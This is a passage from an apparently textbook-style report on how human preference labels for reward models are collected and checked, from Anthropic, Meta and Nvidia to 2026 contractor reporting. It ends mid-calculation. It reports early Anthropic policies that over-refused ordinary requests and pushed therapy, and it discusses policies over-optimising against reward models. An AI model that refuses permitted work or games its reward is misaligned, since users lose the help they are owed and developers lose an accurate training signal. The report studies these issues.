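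The theory assumes that the developer chooses every pair in advance, without knowing which responses are good. Weekly collection breaks this assumption deliberately, because each round compares responses from a model that earlier rounds have already improved. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by splitting a distance d into k equal stages, with a new reward model for each. Adding up the gains from the stages gives

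R(d) = d × (α − β × log d + β × log k)

With the invented values above, a policy that moves a distance of 10 gains 3.1 if it is trained in one stage and 7.3 if it is trained in four. The calculation assumes that every new reward model is as good around its own starting point as the original was, and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues had not tested either assumption. Even if both hold, fresh labels reduce only the loss associated with β, which the researchers attributed mainly to unfamiliar responses. The policy still loses from favouring responses that scored well through random error.

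### Anthropic: conversations with crowdworkers

Anthropic, which later released the Claude models, had already tried collecting preferences repeatedly for an assistant. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) recruited crowdworkers, who do paid tasks online, to hold open-ended conversations with a 52-billion-parameter model. At each turn the crowdworker saw two responses and picked one, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

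The researchers collected helpfulness and harmlessness data separately. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest response. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as help with planning a bank robbery, and chose the more *harmful* response. The researchers reversed these labels for training. Choosing the more harmful response let crowdworkers explore the model's weaknesses thoroughly, but the later turns of these conversations contained few examples of a good answer to a harmful request.

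Early policies learned to refuse, which earned a high harmlessness score but took little skill. Many of them also recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimised for harmlessness and under-optimised for helpfulness. They partly fixed this by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and recommended that other developers ask annotators to choose the better response instead.

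Whereas OpenAI had selected annotators by their agreement with its researchers, Anthropic selected them by how they wrote, guessing that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge well. Its researchers reviewed the roughly 20 most prolific crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who had produced about 80 per cent of the data at that point, and kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. They hired others through Upwork after a similar check. They mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that a large and varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked one.

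When the researchers later labelled about 320 of the comparisons themselves, they agreed with crowdworkers about 63 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. They called this poor compared with OpenAI's results. The sample may have been unusually hard, since the reward model was also several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, as expected if individual errors partly cancelled out over many labels. Errors that crowdworkers share do not cancel out. For example, crowdworkers often preferred responses containing broken web links because few of them checked the links.

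The labels came in three stages:

| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best-of-N, usually with N = 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Policies updated roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

In the weekly stage, the researchers had crowdworkers compare responses from their best policies, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and policy on the combined data. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's responses less varied, so they deployed several versions at once.

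To test whether fresh labels helped, Bai and colleagues trained two helpfulness policies with identical settings. One used 44,000 comparisons from the initial model, and the other used the same number divided equally among the three stages. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture, and extra data can't explain the improvement because the datasets were the same size. Better labeling may explain part of it, though, because the group of crowdworkers changed during the project and the researchers thought its quality had probably improved.

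Anthropic also looked for over-optimisation without collecting more labels. It divided its comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against one of the reward models. Both models gave the policy similar scores until it had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other. This check can miss errors that appear in both halves, such as a preference for responses with broken links.

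### Llama 2: fourteen batches and four grades

Meta collected preferences weekly on a much larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023), its paper on the language models of that name, reports 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 batches. The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last, as Meta brought in more annotators and they became faster. The last three batches supplied 45 per cent of the total, so much of the data came from late versions of the model.

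Annotators wrote a prompt and chose between two responses from different variants of the model. They also rated their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. The prompts were simple in the early batches and more complex later. Meta gathered new preferences before each round of tuning because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on responses unlike those it was trained on.

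Meta gave annotators separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety, and trained a reward model for each. Detailed instructions for making a bomb, for example, might be helpful but are unsafe. During reinforcement learning, Meta used the safety score if the prompt was marked as risky or the response scored below 0.15 for safety, and the helpfulness score otherwise. It excluded safety comparisons in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because it believed people would prefer the safer response.

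The grades set the margin, m, that Meta subtracted from the reward gap:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

Meta tried two sets of margins. From the clearest grade to the least clear, the large margins were 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the small ones were 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. At a reward gap of 1.0, a "significantly better" pair has a loss of 0.69 with the small margin of 1, compared with the 2.13 calculated earlier for the large margin of 3.

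Adding a margin raised average accuracy on helpfulness comparisons only slightly, from 62.5 per cent to 63.0 with the small margin and 62.9 with the large one. The large margin raised accuracy on the clearest pairs from 79.1 to 80.7 per cent but lowered it on the least clear from 54.5 to 54.3. It also pushed scores towards the extremes, which Meta warned could affect reinforcement learning.

Over several months Meta trained five successive versions of the chat model. Training the third only on the best outputs of the second made it worse at some things, including writing rhyming poems, so later versions also trained on the best outputs of earlier ones. To watch for over-optimisation, Meta compared its reward models' scores with those of a more general reward model trained on public data. The scores did not diverge, and Meta suggested that the regular updates might be the reason. That explanation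 is untested because there was no version trained only on old labels to compare against.

### Accuracy on clear and unclear pairs

Meta's grades show where its reward models failed:

| Annotator's grade | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs | Safety model on safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
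| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

Accuracy here means agreement with the choice an annotator recorded, so disagreement among annotators limits it, as it did for InstructGPT. The 54.7 per cent for the least clear pairs could come from a reward model that always picks the response most people prefer, or from one that misses a real difference between the responses. Meta would have needed several labels for each pair to tell which.

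Other evidence suggests that much of the gap comes from disagreement among annotators. According to *Llama 2*, annotators also agreed with each other more often on distinct pairs than on similar ones. In the final evaluation of the chat models, three annotators judged each comparison, and their agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement was lowest when the two competing models won about equally often.

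Near-random labels do limited harm to a reward model, because opposing choices largely cancel out. But an annotator has to read both responses to produce such a label, and the reward model learns little from it. Noise explains the errors at the top of the table less convincingly. When annotators had called their choice significantly better, the helpfulness model still scored the other response higher about one time in five. Some of those annotators may have had unusual tastes, but the model probably also missed differences that most people would see. Meta considered accuracy on these clear pairs the most important for improving the chat model.

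As the chat model improved, annotators more often saw two good responses, and the share of "negligibly better or unsure" labels rose sharply. Average accuracy can therefore fall even while a reward model improves at every grade of preference. Anthropic's final reward model showed a similar decline, from 74 per cent accuracy on comparisons from the initial model to 70 per cent on those from best-of-N and 67 per cent on those from the weekly policies. Such a decline does not show that annotators have become careless, and average accuracies from different projects are little help in judging whose labels are better.

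### Six weeks with a data vendor

Most developers who want human preferences now buy them from a company that manages the annotators. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert describes a small contract of about $500,000 with weekly deliveries over six weeks. The buyer and vendor first agree on detailed instructions, including corner cases and priorities. In the early weeks, the buyer inspects the labels and the two sides narrow the goals and methods. Lambert expects buyers to discard a larger share of the early batches because of poor quality. By the fourth or fifth week, the new data should visibly improve the model.

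This schedule makes it hard to collect fresh responses. Vendors plan their workforces weeks or months ahead, particularly for mathematics and programming, so a buyer whose model is late cannot easily postpone the labelling. The buyer also needs a working training process before the first delivery. Otherwise it cannot tell the vendor what to change, and the labels become outdated while it builds one. Inexperienced teams can spend the last weeks paying annotators to compare responses from models the teams do not trust. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that was never used to train a final model.

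Demonstrations are easier to schedule, because they need not match the responses of any later version of the model.

### Why benchmark accuracy predicts training poorly

Preferences are "on-policy" if they compare responses from the model in training. Lambert uses the term loosely, to include responses from closely related models. A developer could avoid the expense of collecting such data by choosing an existing reward model that does well on a public benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (2025) introduced one such benchmark and tested how well its scores predicted results after training.

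Its researchers used a range of reward models for best-of-N and for reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation. Reward models that were off-policy or had trained on unfamiliar kinds of prompts did well on the benchmark and in best-of-N, but fell behind in reinforcement learning. Even among four good on-policy reward models, all built from the open Tulu models, benchmark scores were a poor guide to the results of reinforcement learning. The four models scored between 60.0 and 68.7 on the benchmark, while the policies trained against them averaged between 59.5 and 60.4 on other tasks.

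The difference between best-of-N and reinforcement learning fits the earlier findings on distance from the starting model. Best-of-N only picks from responses that the starting model already produces, and even with N at 60,000 the KL divergence is only about 10. Stiennon and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a policy to a divergence of 250. A benchmark with fixed responses cannot test a reward model on the text that such a policy will write. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* calls accuracy on such benchmarks "a proxy for a proxy", since developers want a good policy, and the reward model is already a stand-in for what people prefer.

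The evidence for on-policy data is still limited. The *RewardBench 2* comparison varied the reward models' origins and prompts, so it does not isolate the effect of the labels' age. Anthropic's experiment with equal-sized datasets tested fresh labels more directly, but it covered one model and a changing group of crowdworkers. Meta kept public comparisons of other models' responses in its training data after finding that they did no harm. Outsiders can do little to settle the question with newer models because, according to Lambert, no developer of an open model had, as of 2026, released all of its human preference data together with the methods used to collect it.

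## HelpSteer: measuring agreement and filtering preference data

Nvidia paid for three to five judgements of most items in the HelpSteer datasets it released in 2024 and 2025, whereas OpenAI collected one label for most of its comparisons. Nvidia also published its instructions to annotators and its rules for discarding judgements, so outsiders can see how much disagreement it removed to reach its high agreement figures.

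### Correcting agreement for chance

Two annotators who each toss a coin to choose between two responses will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, the measure Nvidia used, corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means annotators agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agreed. For the 73 per cent agreement in OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project, kappa is (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.46.

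Correcting for chance agreement makes the earlier projects roughly comparable. In OpenAI's 2019 project, which had four outputs per item, kappa is 0.17 to 0.28 between annotators and researchers and 0.47 among researchers. In the 2020 project, it is 0.54 between annotators and researchers and 0.46 among researchers. Kappa between Anthropic's crowdworkers and researchers is 0.26, within the range for OpenAI's annotators and researchers in 2019.

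Chance agreement also depends on how often people use each option. If two annotators both choose the second response 80 per cent of the time, they will agree on 68 per cent of pairs by chance, and observed agreement of 73 per cent gives a kappa of only 0.16.

For ratings and graded preferences, a near miss should count less than a wide one. Nvidia therefore used a weighted version:

κ = 1 − (average squared gap between annotators / average squared gap expected by chance)

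On a scale from 0 to 4, a gap of 4 points counts 16 times as much as a gap of 1. Weighted kappas cannot be compared with the unweighted ones above.

### HelpSteer2: ratings from a thousand annotators

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that Scale AI recruited about 1,000 annotators in the United States. Most prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their ChatGPT conversations. The researchers removed non-English prompts and prompts containing code because they did not expect these annotators to judge them well. Annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. An earlier HelpSteer dataset had used 200 annotators and one judgement per response. For HelpSteer2, three people rated each response, and two more rated it if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points.

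At first, the weighted kappa for helpfulness was 0.465. Nvidia and Scale clarified the instructions for awkward cases, such as rating helpfulness when a prompt is unclear. At least two people reviewed every annotation, and Scale removed the work of annotators whom it did not trust or who consistently disagreed with others. Nvidia kept only the three most similar judgements of each item. Together these steps raised kappa to 0.706. Nvidia then dropped the 10 per cent of items on which the remaining helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points, which raised kappa to 0.791. By the end, Nvidia and Scale had discarded about half of the annotations, leaving 10,681 prompts with two responses each.

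Coherence had a kappa of only 0.428, although annotators probably disagreed less about it than about helpfulness. Most responses were coherent, averaging 3.64 out of 4, so even two ratings picked at random would be close. If individual ratings vary about as much as the published scores, the average squared gap between annotators was about 0.5 for coherence and 0.7 for helpfulness. A low kappa can therefore result from items that hardly differ rather than from careless annotation.

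Nvidia tested HelpSteer2 by training reward models on it and scoring them on RewardBench, a public set of 2,985 comparisons between a better and a worse response. A reward model built from Llama 3 70B scored 88.8 per cent when trained on HelpSteer2, 73.9 per cent when trained on Anthropic's public comparisons and 66.1 per cent when trained on the earlier HelpSteer. Anthropic's dataset has more than 160,000 comparisons, roughly 15 times as many as HelpSteer2. Careful labelling probably explains part of the difference in scores, but HelpSteer2 also contains responses from newer and more varied models. A reward model built from Nvidia's larger Nemotron-4 340B scored 92.0 per cent when trained on HelpSteer2.

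### Preferences, reasons and the filter

After rating two responses, annotators also said which was better. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) released these comparisons separately. Annotators could call either response slightly better, better or much better, or reject both as invalid. They could not choose a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look harder for differences. The guidelines put following the prompt's instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. If two responses tied on everything else, annotators were to prefer the shorter one. The comparisons recorded differences that the ratings had missed. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5 per cent of cases.

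Annotators also wrote justifications averaging about four sentences. A language model classified 77.5 per cent of these as discussing helpfulness and 61.4 per cent as discussing correctness, but only 5.9 per cent as mentioning style, such as friendliness or humour. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that annotators had followed the instruction to concentrate on substance, though people can respond to a friendly tone without noticing it, or without admitting it to an employer who has told them what to look for. The justifications did not improve the reward models. A model trained to write a justification before choosing scored 88.1 per cent on RewardBench, compared with 90.0 per cent for one trained only to name the better response.

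Nvidia turned each set of judgements into one label. Negative numbers favour the first response, positive numbers the second, and 3 is the strongest preference. The rules work as follows:

| Judgements | Three most similar | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| −2, 2, 2, 3 | 2, 2, 3 | Keep the pair; the average rounds to 2 |
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | Drop the pair; the judgements span 4 points, above the limit of 2 |
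| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | Leave the pair out of training; the average rounds to 0 |

The limit on the spread of annotators' judgements removed 10 per cent of pairs. Filtering out near-ties, whose judgements averaged to 0, removed another 22 per cent. Agreement between annotators, measured by weighted kappa, rose from 0.489 for the raw judgements to 0.843 after the first filter and 0.878 after the second. The final dataset had 7,118 pairs.

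Much of that rise would occur even if annotators had no idea which response was better. If five people each toss a coin, at least three coins must show the same face, so keeping the three most similar results produces perfect agreement by chance alone. The raw figure of 0.489 better measures how consistently people judged these responses than 0.878, which is the agreement among only the annotations that the filter kept.

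To test whether the filter improved the labels, Wang and colleagues retrained one of their best reward models with the disputed pairs included, and its RewardBench score fell from 93.7 to 92.7. It fell to 92.3 when they also averaged all the judgements instead of the closest three. Filtering thus seems to have helped a little, but the evidence is modest because the researchers used RewardBench scores to pick which saved version of each model to report.

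Nvidia also found a better way to use the strength of a preference. Meta had subtracted a margin from the reward gap, which can produce a high loss even when the reward model already ranks the pair correctly. Nvidia multiplied the whole loss by the strength. For a "much better" label with a strength of 3 and a reward gap of 1.0, Meta's loss is 2.13 and Nvidia's is 0.94. If the model ranks the same pair the wrong way round by 3 points, Meta's loss is 6.00 and Nvidia's is 9.15. A reward model trained with Nvidia's loss scored 92.7 on RewardBench, compared with 91.5 for both the margin loss and the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Combining Nvidia's loss with the helpfulness ratings, and then extrapolating the model's weights, raised the score to 94.1.

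### What a second and third opinion add

Agreement between annotators can be converted into an estimate of their accuracy, under two strong assumptions: every pair has a right answer, and annotators make their mistakes independently. If each annotator is right with probability p, two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73, so p = (1 + √0.46) / 2 = 0.84

Agreement of 73 per cent therefore implies that each annotator is right about 84 per cent of the time. A majority of three is right when all three are, or when exactly two are:

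p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.93

A majority vote of five annotators would be right 97 per cent of the time. OpenAI's 2020 project allows a rough check of the assumptions behind this estimate. In that project, an annotator and a researcher agreed 72 per cent of the time. Under the same assumptions, a majority vote of three annotators would raise agreement to 78 per cent, close to the 77 per cent that OpenAI measured.

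The calculation fails when annotators share a bias. Suppose that in 10 pairs out of 100 the worse response is longer, and every annotator prefers it for its length. Overall agreement can still be 73 per cent if annotators are right 82 per cent of the time on the other 90 pairs. A majority vote of three annotators is then right on only 82 of the 100 pairs, not 93, and adding more annotators cannot raise the total above 90. Measures of agreement cannot reveal the problem, because the annotators agree perfectly on the pairs they all get wrong.

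Nvidia's next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), drew on more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Scale AI supplied annotators for general prompts, science and code, and a translation company called Translated supplied them for 13 languages other than English. Science annotators needed a relevant degree, and code annotators needed software engineering experience. Three to five people judged each pair and gave a short reason. They could search the internet but could not use language models. Filtering much like that used for the previous dataset left 40,476 pairs, with agreement of 0.890 measured by weighted kappa.

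The researchers trained one reward model on the three English subsets and another on the multilingual subset. They tested both on RM-Bench, where the worse response contains a deliberate error. When both responses were concise, each model chose the correct one about 85 per cent of the time. When only the wrong response was long, accuracy fell to 78.3 per cent for the multilingual model and 59.8 per cent for the English model. The English model favoured length more even though agreement was higher in the English subsets, at about 0.90, than in the multilingual one, at 0.857. The subsets also differed in prompts, languages and vendor, so the annotators' tastes may not fully explain the difference between the models.

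The two models also show how hard it is to judge labels by a benchmark. The multilingual model had the best RM-Bench score among the conventional reward models, 82.4 per cent, against 79.9 for the English one. The English model led on JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can spot the correct answer, with 73.7 per cent. When Nvidia used each model to train Llama 3.3 70B, the English one raised its Arena Hard score from 62.4 to 87.0, and the multilingual one only to 69.8. However, a language model judges the answers in Arena Hard, and such judges can themselves favour longer answers.

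### Other ways to check annotators

Repeated labels are expensive. Three labels on one pair cost as much as one label on each of three pairs, and OpenAI chose the second option in 2020. Nvidia's tests do not settle which is better, because they never compared the two for the same money. Developers therefore combine repeated labels with other checks:

| Check | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
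| Entrance test | Applicants take a course and complete trial items before they join | Standards that change later |
| Test items with known answers | Managers slip items they have already labelled into ordinary work | Mistakes on hard items, since the known answers tend to come from clear cases |
| Calibration round | Annotators label the same small batch, discuss the differences and receive clearer instructions | Errors that the whole group shares |
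| Expert review | A more experienced person rereads finished labels | Errors the reviewer accepts because a label is already there |
| Adjudication | Extra annotators or an expert settle a disputed item | Disputes that have no right answer |
| Monitoring of agreement | Managers compare each annotator with others on shared items | The difference between a careless annotator and a careful one with a minority view |

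Discussion had the largest measured effect of the cases so far, bringing OpenAI's researchers close to full agreement on the hardest comparisons of 2020. It is also among the slowest checks, and a confident colleague can persuade others of a wrong answer.

Removing annotators who often disagree with others will raise a team's agreement, whether or not they were the worst annotators. Scale removed annotators with consistently low agreement, which would have excluded careless people but could also have excluded people whose preferences were merely unusual.

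### Disagreement without error

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied disagreement between annotators, using the individual judgements behind HelpSteer2, including those Nvidia had filtered out, and MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators judged each pair. They counted a pair as divergent if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them felt more than a slight preference. This was true of 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs. In one example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response sets out the considerations in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the recipient's taste.

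The researchers read samples of these pairs to work out why people had disagreed. A pair could have several causes:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Factual errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

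Zhang and colleagues concluded that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. Classifying the disagreements required judgement, and the three researchers who did it agreed with a kappa of just under 0.6. Errors in the responses also contributed to disagreement in up to a quarter of cases, where one annotator may have missed the error. Still, the results undermine the accuracy calculation's assumption that each pair has a right answer. For the necklace question, averaging more votes only gives a more precise estimate of how many people like short answers.

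Reward model scores show little of this disagreement. One widely used model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, gave the response it scored higher an average 0.84 probability of being preferred when annotators agreed on a winner, and 0.76 when most of them called the pair a tie. Zhang and colleagues also trained their own reward models, which separated the two responses about as strongly when annotators diverged as when they agreed. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority label did not solve the problem.

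*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) traces such failures to "hidden context", information that affects annotators' choices but is not part of the reward model's input. Suppose 100 people compare a technical and a plain explanation of a medical condition. Sixty have medical training and find the technical version slightly better, by 1 point each. The other 40 cannot follow it and find it worse by 5 points each. The reward model receives only the text and learns that 60 per cent prefer the technical version, which gives a reward gap of 0.41. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1 and equal starting odds, the optimal policy writes the technical version 98 per cent of the time. Training counts each choice equally, regardless of how much better or worse the version is for the annotator, so the policy favours the technical version even though giving it to all 100 people would leave them 140 points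 worse off in total than the plain one.

As a remedy, *Distributional Preference Learning* and Zhang and colleagues propose reward models that predict a range of scores for each response. A wide range suggests that people may disagree about the response. The developer can then train the policy to avoid responses that some people would find very bad, or to ask the user a question before answering. Zhang and colleagues' model distinguished pairs that annotators disagreed on from those they agreed on better than standard reward models did, scoring 0.16 higher on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. Training and testing such models requires the individual judgements that Nvidia's filter was designed to average or remove.

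### Labels from language models

A language model can also choose between two responses, at far lower cost than a person. Lambert writes that developers use this AI feedback to replace or supplement human labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes the method as replacing the probability that a person prefers a response with the probability that a model does. The result depends on how closely the two probabilities match and how the difference affects training.

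Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, replaced all the human preference labels with model-generated ones. Policies trained on a model's labels performed about as well as those trained on human labels in summarisation and in helpful and harmless dialogue. Even when the labelling model was the same as the starting policy, training on its labels improved on a baseline trained only to imitate demonstrations. Individual annotators often disagree on these tasks, so a model may only need to match a typical annotator to be a useful substitute.

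Labels from models have biases of their own. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference*, GPT-4 tends to prefer its own responses and those of models trained to resemble it. The order of the responses can also affect its choice. Wang and colleagues cite position biases of 25 to 75 per cent for GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, while their own annotators chose the second response only about 5 percentage points more often than the first. OpenAI's terms also restrict the use of GPT-4's output to train competing models, which is a legal obstacle for commercial developers.

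A benchmark can hide these biases if its reference answers come from the same model as the labels. In October 2024 Nvidia's best reward model trailed the Skywork model by 5.7 points on the hardest conversation questions in RewardBench. Wang and colleagues found that the gap was at most 2.2 points on sets with human answers, but 10.8 to 19.2 points on sets with GPT-4's answers. Skywork's training data included GPT-4's judgements, so its lead probably came largely from learning GPT-4's preferences.

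Other projects use people to correct a model's labels. In *RLTHF* (2025), a language model labels all the data following general instructions, and a reward model learns from those labels. The researchers use the reward model's scores on its own training data to find labels that are probably wrong, send those to people to correct, and repeat the process. If a model mislabels 2,000 of 10,000 pairs, people who check 2,000 pairs at random will find about 400 errors, while a perfect search would lead them to all 2,000. *RLTHF* reports matching the quality of full human annotation with less than half of the human work. The search may miss more of the mistakes that the language model makes consistently, because the reward model can learn them as correct.

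*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) applies the same division of labour on a far larger scale. Its dataset has 40 million preference pairs, 26 million of them curated. People judged some pairs carefully, and language models guided by those judgements handled the rest. Even one human label per curated pair would have meant about 18 times as many labels as Meta collected for Llama 2, so models must have done most of the labelling. The largest reward model, with 8 billion parameters, ranked first among open reward models on all seven benchmarks in the paper. A model with 1.7 billion parameters beat the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model on average.

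In these results, human labels have the clearest advantage where the work needs expertise or the labelling model has its own bias. In 2025, Wang and colleagues knew of no evidence on how well a language model playing a specialist could judge responses in place of a real one. They noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data, although all three had access to some of the strongest models.

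## OpenAI's contractors in 2026: rating tasks, audits and false labels

OpenAI described its early annotators in its research papers, but most public information about its 2026 contractors comes from leaked documents and a few anonymous workers, whose accounts the technology news site 404 Media published in two articles that September. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of people to read real ChatGPT conversations and to rate and critique the chatbot's replies. The second article, published eight days later, was about contractors who had used a language model to do that kind of work for them.

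### A rating task in Project Lily

IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, a summary of the first article, describes the task. A contractor, called a prompt reviewer, reads an anonymised excerpt from a real conversation and summarises what the user was trying to accomplish. The reviewer then critiques several versions of ChatGPT's response and rates them from 1 to 7. Each conversation comes with a "user memories summary", an overview of the person's earlier interactions with ChatGPT that can include personal circumstances and sometimes a location. These reviewers therefore have more information than InstructGPT's annotators, who had to infer what a customer wanted from the prompt.

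Many of the criteria concern style. Reviewers are supposed to steer ChatGPT towards restrained, professional language with fewer emojis, less "AI-speak" and less of the flattery for which GPT-4o had been heavily criticised. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* also describes a rule against claiming human experience. ChatGPT may say that it found some information but may not begin a sentence with "as a chef, I like to". Reviewers flag obvious factual mistakes but do not otherwise grade accuracy, so a polite, well-judged response with a subtle error could still earn a 7. Tom's Hardware infers that other teams probably check facts.

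Some of these details are better supported than others. The style targets and memory summaries come from leaked documents. The pay figure of more than $50 an hour comes from one contractor, who also said that the work was repetitive and that the guidelines changed often and sometimes contradicted one another. OpenAI told 404 Media that it filters out names, addresses and other identifying details before reviewers see a conversation, but acknowledged that the filter can miss some. This statement confirms that people read the conversations, but not how they rate the responses.

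The leaked material does not identify the model in training, according to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, a Russian-language account of the first article. None of the reporting establishes whether the ratings train a reward model. They could, since a reviewer who rates four responses to one prompt 6, 5, 5 and 2 produces five preference labels and one tie. But for InstructGPT, OpenAI used ratings from 1 to 7 to evaluate models, not to train them.

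### Contractors who audit other contractors

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) draws on further internal documents and the accounts of three contractors who worked on various OpenAI projects. According to one document, more than ten thousand contractors worked on such projects. The researchers answered questions from InstructGPT's team of 40 in a chat room, but they cannot do this for so many people, and some contractors review the work of others.

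Reviewers also try to catch contractors who use AI. They look for repeated words, chatbot-like punctuation such as too many dashes, and work that arrives very quickly. Their instructions forbid them to use AI themselves, including Grammarly and translation tools, and ban AI detectors such as GPTZero as unreliable. Reviewers must judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue, and must not tell a contractor why they suspect AI, because that would make AI use easier to hide.

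A contractor who is not told why they are suspected of using AI cannot correct a habit that looks like AI or point out a mistake by the reviewer. In 2020, by contrast, OpenAI's researchers showed annotators where their choices differed from those of others, so that both sides could find out who had missed something.

All three contractors told Cox that reviewers may not use AI, and two said that people had been dismissed for doing so. One of them said this happened "all the time" and that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Another admitted to using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. These accounts don't establish the rate of AI use, because dismissals include only the people whom reviewers caught and would rise with stricter checking even if nobody's behaviour changed.

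Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that hires people to train AI models. Mercor replied that it hires experts for their judgement, that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it invests heavily in detecting misuse. It also said that it removes experts from a project immediately once it confirms that they used AI for a task.

### How often annotators use AI

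Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, made an early measurement of language model use by workers on Mechanical Turk. They paid crowdworkers a dollar each to condense abstracts of medical papers to about 100 words, and received 46 different summaries around the start of June 2023. GPTZero detected only six of ten summaries that the researchers had produced with ChatGPT, so they trained their own detector on ChatGPT's summaries and on human ones from an older study. It correctly classified about 99 per cent of held-out examples.

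The detector attributed 21 of the 46 summaries to AI when the threshold was a 50 per cent probability, and 15 when it was 98 per cent. These counts give the paper's estimate of 33 to 46 per cent, but with so few summaries the margins of error run from 20 to 61 per cent. The researchers also logged keystrokes and found that only five summaries were typed without any pasting. The detector classified all five as human.

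A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated the prevalence of such use at around 30 per cent. Asking workers not to use a language model and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that by about half.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, repeated the exercise with newer models. In July and August 2025 they asked 250 people in the United States for their views on drones and privacy. They suspected participants of using AI if they copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted something for every open question, or admitted to using AI. These criteria flagged 8 per cent of the people who took the basic five-minute survey on Prolific, a platform popular with academic researchers, and 83.7 per cent on Mechanical Turk. About two in five of the Mechanical Turk participants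 had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some supposedly separate respondents were working together.

These figures can't be assumed to apply to OpenAI's contractors, who go through a recruiter and may earn $50 an hour, but they do show how much depends on where a developer finds its annotators. They also cast doubt on unusual speed as a sign of AI use, which OpenAI's reviewers look for. Suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes over the survey, against about six for everyone else. The gap could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that people who use AI finish early. Even so, in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), 28 of the 44 researchers who reported noticing AI-written answers in their own crowdsourced data named unusual speed as a sign. Only five had used an automatic detector.

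Reading for style works better, at least for now. The two researchers who judged the drone answers by eye missed 11 people flagged by the copying records or their own admissions, and suspected six whom those checks had cleared. Nobody knows for certain which of these people used AI. A user who asked the model for plainer prose would be harder to spot.

All of these studies looked for signs of AI use in written text. A preference label is a click or a number, so it has no writing style to analyze. In Project Lily, an auditor can examine the written summary and critique, but they won't reveal a contractor who writes both unaided and asks a chatbot for the scores.

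### What false labels do to the reward gap

A fourth contractor told Cox that they had paid no attention and chosen responses at random, or had deliberately chosen the worst one. They had trained models for various AI companies, but Cox's report does not link this contractor to OpenAI. The Bradley–Terry model can be used to work out how each habit affects a reward model.

Suppose that honest annotators prefer response A to response B 75 per cent of the time. With enough labels, the fitted reward gap is the logarithm of the odds, log(0.75 / 0.25), or 1.10. Now let 20 per cent of the labels come from people who click at random. Half of their clicks land on A, so the recorded rate becomes

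0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.70

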